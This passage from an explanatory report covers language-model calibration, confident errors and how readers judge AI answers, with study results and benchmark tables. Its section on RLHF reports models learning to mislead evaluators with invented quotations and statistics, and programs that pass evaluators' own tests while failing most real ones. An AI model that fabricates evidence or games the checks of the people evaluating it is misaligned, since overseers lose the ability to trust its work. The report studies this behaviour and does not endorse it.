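Shen also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%, with 95% statistical confidence. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold. In two of these, both on ARC, the model was already so accurate that the threshold could accept nearly all its answers.

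The third was Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where 43.6% of the answers passed the threshold, and 14.2% of those were wrong. The model's confidence was somewhat informative here, since recalibration changed a stated 100% to 94% and a stated 90% to about 70%. But for every 100 questions, the threshold withheld about 41 right answers, more than half of all the right ones, along with about 15 wrong answers.

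A threshold that works on one kind of question may also fail on another. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

### Evidence from larger models

Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could assess their own answers when prompted. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was often too high, but that calibration tended to improve as models became more capable.

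ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were spatial puzzles and a quarter were precise calculations. Another quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The rest were "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered all the questions three times and gave a probability that each answer was correct. One person also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

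The last column of the table, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the best Brier score each model could get by stating the same confidence every time. For a model with accuracy a, that score is a(1 − a).

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Best score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
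| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

A model can score below the last column only if its confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and both GPT-5 models in the table score clearly below it, which a model that always stated 90% confidence could not do. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing from varying its confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by always stating 55%.

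Some of this success may come from recognising the type of question. A model that states 25% for every unknowable question and 95% for every calculation would score well overall, even though its stated confidence would not separate right calculations from wrong ones. On unknowable questions, the better models mostly stated 25%, the chance of a blind guess being right, although they were right more often than that.

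ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that size and reasoning effort both predict calibration. In the Claude and Gemini ranges, the larger model of each generation had the lower Brier score. Within GPT-5, the evidence is weaker. The full model at low reasoning effort scored 0.141, worse than the smaller Mini (0.131) and Nano (0.133). More effort helped up to a point, as the standard setting scored 0.117 and the high setting 0.121. Most of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

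Accuracy also explains part of larger models' advantage. GPT-5 Standard had a better Brier score than Nano, but Nano improved more on the best score it could have achieved by stating the same confidence for every answer (by 0.075, compared with 0.062 for Standard). The scoring method may have made Nano look better than it was, because Nano declined nearly a fifth of the questions and the researchers counted each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence. In the three pairs of Claude models and in Gemini 3.1, the larger model did better even after this adjustment for accuracy.

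Newer models did not always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score of all, behind both older Gemini 2.5 models. But Flash-Lite is a small, cheap version, so its size may matter more than its release date. Gemini Pro improved from 0.213 to 0.103 between versions 2.5 and 3.1, and Claude Opus from 0.191 to 0.103 between versions 4.1 and 4.6.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also note that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. This comparison sounds more damning than it is. A model that gets half the questions right and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25.

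### Too confident on hard questions, not confident enough on easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and got 79% right. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law school admission test. On easier science and reading questions, every model except Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident.

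Psychologists have found the same "hard-easy effect" in people. A simple explanation is that confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 55% on hard ones, while its confidence falls only from 90% to 75%. The model is then 5 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. An average over both would hide much of the problem, and would depend on the share of hard questions in the test.

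Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the real figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

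The right-hand column of the table shows how much overconfidence grew for each point of added difficulty. A value of 1 means that confidence did not change with difficulty, and 0 means that it fell by one point for each point of added difficulty.

| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE | Growth in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models (average) | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
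| Six chat models (average) | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.732 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 |

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, were far better calibrated than chat models although they were barely more accurate. They were better calibrated because they stated lower confidence on harder questions, whereas calibration improved in Shen's small models because accuracy rose toward a fixed stated confidence. Size alone did not improve calibration. Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B, but its stated confidence was higher by an even larger margin, so it was worse calibrated.

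Difficulty is unusually easy to see in LifeEval, because a margin of one year is obviously harder than one of 20. A question about Edda Quenby's birthplace looks just like one about Dante's, so a model has to estimate from its own weights whether it can answer. The good results of reasoning models on LifeEval may therefore not carry over to recalling rare facts.

### Calibration before and after post-training

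*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six open-weight models before and after post-training, using the probabilities they gave to each of the four options in MMLU questions. The figures after post-training are for the usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
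| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but less well calibrated. Post-training pushed the probabilities closer to 0% and 100% than the gain in accuracy justified. The larger model in each family was then better calibrated than the smaller one, but still worse than it had been before post-training. Without the chat format, post-training increased the calibration error by 13.1 points on average. Using the chat format added another 2.7 points.

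The ratings used for training may be the reason. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research in which reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were right.

Post-training may make a model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones even as its calibration gets worse. An earlier section mentioned evidence that post-training raised AUROC, which measures this separation, for Qwen3 models of all the sizes tested. A program could learn how the model's stated confidence relates to its accuracy and use that relationship, but a person who takes "95%" literally would be misled.

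The researchers also found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. They placed each of the four options in either the model's earlier reply or the user's message, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to come from the model. It was higher for both right and wrong options. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points.

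Only one option can be right, so the four percentages for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% for those presented as the user's. Pasting an answer into a new message as if someone else had written it therefore gives a more realistic figure, though usually still too high.

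### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model might give a wrong answer with high certainty simply because it had learned a falsehood. To rule this out, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model had already shown it could answer.

Researchers tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on trivia questions from TriviaQA and search queries from Natural Questions. Each model saw three worked examples and then answered each question six times, once choosing the most probable token at each step and five times sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers counted a model as knowing an answer only if all six replies matched the reference answer exactly. By this test, the models knew about two thirds of the answers in TriviaQA and a third of those in Natural Questions.

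The researchers then asked the same models the known questions with a different introduction, such as an ordinary request for help or an instruction to be accurate. With the most natural introductions, the models got 4% to 5% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 11% of those from Natural Questions. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

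Six matching replies are good evidence that a model can produce the answer, but they don't show that it can do so in every context. As a check, Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' internal vectors in a direction associated with correct answers. This adds no new facts, so it should help mainly where a model already has the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the distinction between known and unknown questions, although most errors on known questions remained.

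The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. They did not ask the models to state their confidence. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were still on the certain side of the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

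These are shares of errors, not of all answers. When certainty is measured by token probability, Mistral 7B makes highly certain errors on roughly 1% of the TriviaQA questions whose answers it knows and 4% of those from Natural Questions. In one of the tests in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the threshold for counting a Mistral answer as "highly certain" was a probability of only 50%.

Post-training made confident errors more common. In the same test, the original Mistral assigned a probability of at least 50% to about a fifth of its wrong answers on known questions, while the post-trained version assigned at least 90% to about a fifth of its wrong answers. Greater size did not remove the problem. Gemma 2 27B was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more certain.

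Newer commercial models also get questions wrong when they can correctly state the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose between two similar scientists. Each description fitted both scientists except for one decisive fact. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as options. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and models made many of these errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the decisive facts. The error rates don't measure how certain the models were.

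Any detector that withholds only uncertain answers misses confident errors. A stricter threshold would catch more of them, but it would also withhold more right answers, many of which have low certainty. In *HACK*, methods based on uncertainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. Trained detectors that use a model's internal vectors lost less accuracy on confident errors, but still missed some.

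Rewording a question might reveal confident errors that asking again in the same words may miss. These errors recurred across different introductions more often than other errors did, but for Natural Questions the overlap between any two introductions still averaged only 13% to 41%. Most of them therefore depended on the wording, and a second wording could have produced a different answer, or at least a less certain one.

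## Whether readers notice wrong answers

Most chatbot users never see the probabilities behind an answer. They judge it by its wording, length and stated reasons, and by what they already know about the subject. In a review, *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (2026), Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin separate three things that research on these judgements often merges. Scepticism is recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking, verification is consulting other sources, and reliance is using the response in a decision. A reader can be sceptical of an answer and still rely on it, for example because checking takes too long.

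### Judging an answer from its explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well readers can judge an answer from its text alone. The 301 participants were native English speakers living in the United States. Each saw a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

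GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers recorded each model's own confidence, which the participants did not see. For multiple choice, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, and for trivia, the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false. The table compares the two kinds of confidence for ordinary explanations, using AUROC (0.5 is chance).

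| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they overestimated how often the models were right, especially on the multiple-choice questions. The models' accuracy was low because the researchers chose questions from the whole range of model confidence, so readers saw far more wrong answers than most users would.

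The participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same option. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who thought they knew a subject fairly well were not clearly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers. Their AUROC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and the calibration error was about 29 points in both groups. Participants rated their own knowledge, so real experts might do better.

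In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind of response gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, in about nine words. Readers trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC on this task was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

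Suppose a model says that Edda Quenby was born in Leeds and adds a paragraph about the city's engineering firms. The paragraph could be entirely true without being evidence of where she was born. A specialist might find a mistake in it that suggests the answer is wrong, but most readers in this study could not use explanations that way.

A friendly tone may have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it gave them false information. Verification tools made users more sceptical. Developers can change the tone and length of a model's answers through post-training or instructions, without adding training text, so a newer model may seem more trustworthy for reasons unrelated to what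 it has learned.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers can't see a model's confidence, the model could state it in words. In the second experiment, the explanations also began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed these phrases closely for all three models.

At first the phrases had no connection to the model's confidence, because the researchers showed every question in all the styles. They then simulated a system that matches its phrases to its confidence. They set two cut-offs on the model's confidence and kept only the judgements in which the reader had seen "not sure" with low confidence, "somewhat sure" with medium confidence or "sure" with high confidence. In these judgements, readers were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than readers of ordinary explanations. The gap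 between readers and models narrowed on both measures, though readers' calibration error generally remained higher than the models'.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Participants could tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but didn't know enough to correct them. The warning might be more useful outside an experiment, where readers could look up answers they doubted.

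If a system matches its wording to the model's confidence, the wording can be no more informative than that confidence. When the model is highly certain of a wrong answer, as in the tests by Simhi and colleagues, the system would add "I am sure" to the answer and make readers more likely to accept it.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's ordinary explanations sound more certain than its probabilities warrant. Once the model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. Post-training on human ratings may also contribute, because people tend to prefer long and detailed answers.

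### Training on human ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will rate highly, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If the raters overlook some kinds of error, training can favour answers that contain them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether people notice wrong answers by having them judge the output of two 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the first model's answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their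 own test cases.

The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. The general reward came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The task-specific reward came from people's judgements of arguments about similar passages.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
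|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate after training, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. For questions about passages, evaluators accepted 47% of these wrong answers before training with the general reward and 70% afterwards. The questions were the same both times, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the rise.

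Evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540). But the wrong answers had changed. Before RLHF, an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, arguments were more consistent and supported wrong answers with more believable invented evidence. In one case, the model made up quotations with economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

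After RLHF, the programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set for that problem. The version from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test the evaluator tried, so its failure was easier to find.

The programming result may overstate the effect of ordinary training. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training came close to rewarding programs for passing the evaluators' own checks. The general reward used for questions is more typical because it came from ordinary users' votes.

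The time limit also matters, because reading a 5,000-token passage at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, five times as long as evaluators had. With more time, they might have caught many of the invented quotations by comparing them with the passage.

When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the models to mislead evaluators. The two 7-billion-parameter models are now old, and later training methods may have stronger or weaker effects.

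The experiment kept model size and pretraining text the same, so it provides no evidence that training on more text makes errors more convincing. It does show how comparing two generations of chatbots could mislead. If the newer one had more training text and more RLHF, readers might miss more of its errors because of the RLHF alone.

### Why people miss rare errors

Errors can also become easier to miss as they become rarer, even if they are no more convincing. When people search for something rare, as airport security staff and radiologists do, they report it less readily, so they miss a larger share of cases and raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

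*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses laboratory data in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. The students knew what share of each block of images was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and their miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common.

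Taking a majority vote usually reduced errors, but at 10% it made the misses worse. Suppose three people each recognise a cancerous cell with probability *p*, independently of one another. The majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. With *p* at 48.9%, the majority misses 51.6% of the cells, slightly more than one person does. Adding more people makes it worse still.

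A simple calculation from signal detection theory shows why rarity can have this effect on someone whose eyesight or knowledge hasn't changed. Imagine a reader who gets an impression of how suspicious each answer is. The impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for right answers and on 2 for wrong ones. To make as few mistakes as possible in total, the reader should reject an answer when its suspiciousness is above

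1 + ½ ln((1 − π)/π)

where π is the share of answers that are wrong. If half are wrong, this threshold is 1, and if one in ten is wrong, it is about 2.1. The table applies the formula to 10,000 answers.

| Error rate | Wrong answers | Share of them missed | Wrong answers missed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 16% | 793 | 793 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 28% | 847 | 541 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 54% | 539 | 161 |
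| 1% | 100 | 90% | 90 | 5 |

The reader's AUROC is 0.92 in every row. The rarity of errors alone raises the share missed from 16% to 90%, because a suspicious-looking answer is more likely to be a false alarm when nearly all answers are right. The number of missed errors rises slightly between the first two rows, although the reader sees 2,000 fewer wrong answers. It then falls, and the reader misses far fewer errors at an error rate of 1% than at 50%.

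People's recall falls because they adjust their threshold to what they expect. An automatic detector with a fixed threshold would keep the same recall, as an earlier section showed.

The hypothetical reader treats missing an error and rejecting a right answer as equally bad. Someone checking drug doses should use a much lower threshold for rejecting an answer, and would miss fewer errors as a result. Real people may not adjust their thresholds optimally. Epping and colleagues attribute the prevalence effect to biases in both how people evaluate what they see and how they respond.

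### A field experiment with medical images

Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images appeared unlabelled to users, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The rest were test images, and the app told users the correct answer after each one. For some users, 20% of the test images were cancerous, and for others 50%.

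When cancerous cells were as common in the test images as in the unlabelled ones, individual users missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half the test images were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, even though the unlabelled images were no different. Feedback gave users a sense of how common cancerous cells were, and this was enough to change how many they found.

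Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers corrected these probabilities with a method much like the Platt scaling that Shen applied to language models. When 20% of the test images were cancerous, a majority vote of nine yes-or-no judgements missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine probabilities, with corrections before and after averaging, reduced the misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

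The true share of cancerous cells among the unlabelled images stayed at 20%, so the experiment shows the effect of feedback, not of actual rarity. The laboratory study is better evidence on rarity. Both studies had people classify images by eye, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer can search for a second source. But chatbot readers rarely get regular feedback on which answers were wrong.

If the prevalence effect carries over to text, it would make a more accurate model's errors harder to notice, even if they looked just like a less accurate model's. A company that employs people to check a model's answers could counter this by planting known errors among the answers and telling the checkers afterwards which ones they missed. The results from DiagnosUs suggest that this would help the checkers find other errors, but also lead them to raise more false alarms.

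### Paying someone to check

Checking also takes effort, which may seem wasted when almost every answer is right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that organisations find it harder and more expensive to motivate human checkers as AI becomes more reliable. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative used generative AI to help summarise their argument in *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

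In a simplified version, checking an answer costs a worker *c* dollars of effort and always reveals an error if there is one. The employer cannot see whether the worker has checked, so it pays a bonus *b* for each error caught. If a share *p* of the answers is wrong, checking is worthwhile for the worker only if

b ≥ c/p

If checking an answer takes 1 dollar of effort, the bonus for catching an error must be at least 10 dollars at an error rate of 10% and 100 dollars at 1%. The employer still pays an average of 1 dollar per answer, because it pays the larger bonus less often. But each caught error costs ten times as much at the lower rate, so checking makes sense only if an unnoticed error would do more than 100 dollars of damage.

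A different contract explains why total pay would rise, which this version alone does not. The employer pays a wage for every answer and withholds it if an error later comes to light. A worker who skips a check loses the wage only when that answer is wrong, so the wage must also be at least *c/p*. The employer now pays 10 dollars per answer at an error rate of 10% and 100 dollars at 1%. This is worthwhile only if an unnoticed error does more than 100 dollars of damage in the first case and more than 10,000 in the second.

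Workers' dislike of risk would also raise the cost, since many people would turn down a 1% chance of 100 dollars for work they would do for a guaranteed 1 dollar. Professional pride or fear of blame could lower the cost, since a doctor, for example, may check a dose carefully without a bonus.

According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation facing these costs might reasonably delay adopting AI, use it unchecked and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff attentive. The initiative also recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to check. If 1,000 answers contained 10 errors, all among 100 recognisable answers, the error rate within that group would be 10% instead of 1%, and the bonus could drop from 100 dollars to 10. Zhou and colleagues found that older models made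 unexpected errors on easy questions, which would make such targeted checking difficult.

The argument is theoretical, and the summary includes no measurements of how carefully people check answers. The argument is about error rate, not model size. A larger model makes it harder to motivate people to check its answers only if the model makes fewer errors, which is itself a benefit.

### How errors change people's reliance

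Readers might protect themselves by relying less on a model after seeing it fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 577 US adults. Participants first saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, in tasks that paid 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. A higher bid meant more reliance on the tool.

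| Errors seen | Average bid | Highest worthwhile bid if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 in 10 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 in 10 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column multiplies the 50-cent reward by the share of successes that participants had seen. Participants bid less after seeing more errors, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents, while the drop in success rate would have justified a fall of 20 cents. Those who saw the most reliable version also bid far less than it seemed to be worth. Ten diagrams are a small sample, so participants may have relied partly on what they already believed about AI. They also had to write the instructions for the tool, and may have bid less because of the effort or the risk of writing them badly.

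The errors affected either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to reduce reliance more, because they are more surprising. The average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The study showed participants which diagrams were wrong, so they did not have to find the errors themselves. In everyday use, people can react only to the errors they notice. In the invented example from the first section, readers notice 15 of model A's 30 wrong answers and 4 of model C's 20. They would probably trust C more because they have seen it fail less often, even though they miss 16 of its errors and 15 of A's.

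Readers' circumstances also affect whether they accept wrong answers. Investor.bg, in a Bulgarian version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a February 2026 University of Pennsylvania study of "cognitive surrender", the tendency to accept information from AI whether or not it is true. People were more likely to do this when they were short of time, faced a complex task or did not fully understand what they were asking about. Evaluators in the RLHF experiment were short of time and faced a complex task, which may be one reason they accepted so many wrong answers.

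Users can catch even very plausible errors when they already know the facts. The same news report describes a woman who asked Claude to add keywords to her CV. Claude also changed her university from City University of Seattle to the University of Washington and deleted her master's degree. She noticed because she knew where she had studied. An employer reading the CV would have had little reason to suspect either error.

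### Comparing readers across model sizes

None of these experiments measured how model scale affects readers. Readers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues were about equally poor at judging all three models, but the models came from two companies and did not all answer the same questions. Wen and colleagues kept model size fixed and changed the post-training, while Anthis and colleagues set the error rates themselves. The Nature study of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM did not compare readers across model sizes.

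A direct test would show the same readers answers from several sizes of one model family, all trained on the same pretraining text and given the same post-training. Each model's answers would include the same share of wrong ones, say 20%, and readers would see all the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. Since readers trust longer explanations more, the answers would need to be similar in length, or researchers would have to adjust for length. If readers still missed a larger share of the largest model's errors, the rarity of those errors could not be the reason.

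The choice of questions would affect what such a result means. Using only questions that all the models got wrong would show whether larger models word their errors more convincingly or make errors closer to the truth. But those would mostly be hard questions, because the largest model answers the easy ones correctly. Sampling from all the errors each model makes would also capture how errors shift towards harder questions as models get larger. Both samples would be useful, because a difference found only in the second would come from which questions larger models get wrong and not from how they write.

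A second group of readers could see each model's answers at its natural error rate. Comparing the two groups would show how much more often readers miss errors when errors are rare, and the second group's results would give each model's undetected error rate. This part would require many more readers. If each reader checks 40 answers, collecting 400 judgements of wrong answers takes 50 readers at an error rate of 20%, but 1,000 readers at 1%.

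To isolate the effect of training data, researchers would have to repeat the test with models of the same size, trained on different amounts of similar text and given the same post-training. Using smaller models would reduce the cost, but readers might react differently to errors from the largest ones.

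## A benchmark that penalises wrong answers: AA-Omniscience

Experiments with readers are slow and expensive, so most comparisons of current models rely on automatic tests. These tests usually score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, subtracts a point for a wrong answer but not for abstaining. Its results show how often recent models are wrong, but not how many of those errors a reader would miss.

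### Hard questions with short answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original test in *AA-Omniscience*. They built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation, academic publications and similar sources. It rewrote or dropped questions that were ambiguous or asked about trivial details of a source, such as the date a web page was last edited. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard.

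Each question has one short answer, such as a name, date or number, that only an expert in the field should know. Models answer from what they learned in training, without documents or search. The instructions ask for only the answer and state that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer wrongly, but they don't mention a penalty for wrong answers.

One question in the benchmark asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and puts it in one of four classes.

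| Reply | Class |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partly correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| Not certain without checking a source | Not attempted |

Some of the grading rules are debatable. If the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a program, "1.5" counts as incorrect. If the reply to a question about who proposed a thought experiment is "I don't know", followed by two possible philosophers, it counts as not attempted even when one of the two is right, so hedged guesses aren't penalised.

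### Accuracy, hallucination rate and index

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, and *N* their total. The three published figures are

accuracy = c/N

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i)/N

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0. The hallucination rate is the share of non-correct replies that are wrong, which is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Zhou and colleagues calculated the same rate for GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM, but without a class for partly correct answers.

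The share of questions a model gets wrong is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not answer correctly. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% in November 2025. It therefore got 0.81 × 61%, or about 49%, of all questions wrong, and its index was about 39 − 49, or −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%, so it got about 31% wrong and scored about 5.

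The table gives the same calculation for five models. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released shortly after the test appeared, come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |
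| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41% | 12 | 44% |

(The published index for Gemini 3 Pro was 13. The difference comes from rounding.)

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at the launch, yet most of the answers it gave were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was more than three times as high, but its answers were more likely to be right. Haiku's rate was low because it left most questions unanswered and so gave few wrong answers in total. The hallucination rate alone doesn't show how often a model answers or how often those answers are wrong, and someone choosing a model needs to know both.

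Only three of the 36 models in the original comparison had an index above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, describes all the others as more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. The researchers had chosen questions that were hard for models of that time, so the same models would be right far more often on everyday questions.

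### Version 1.1 and the results from autumn 2026

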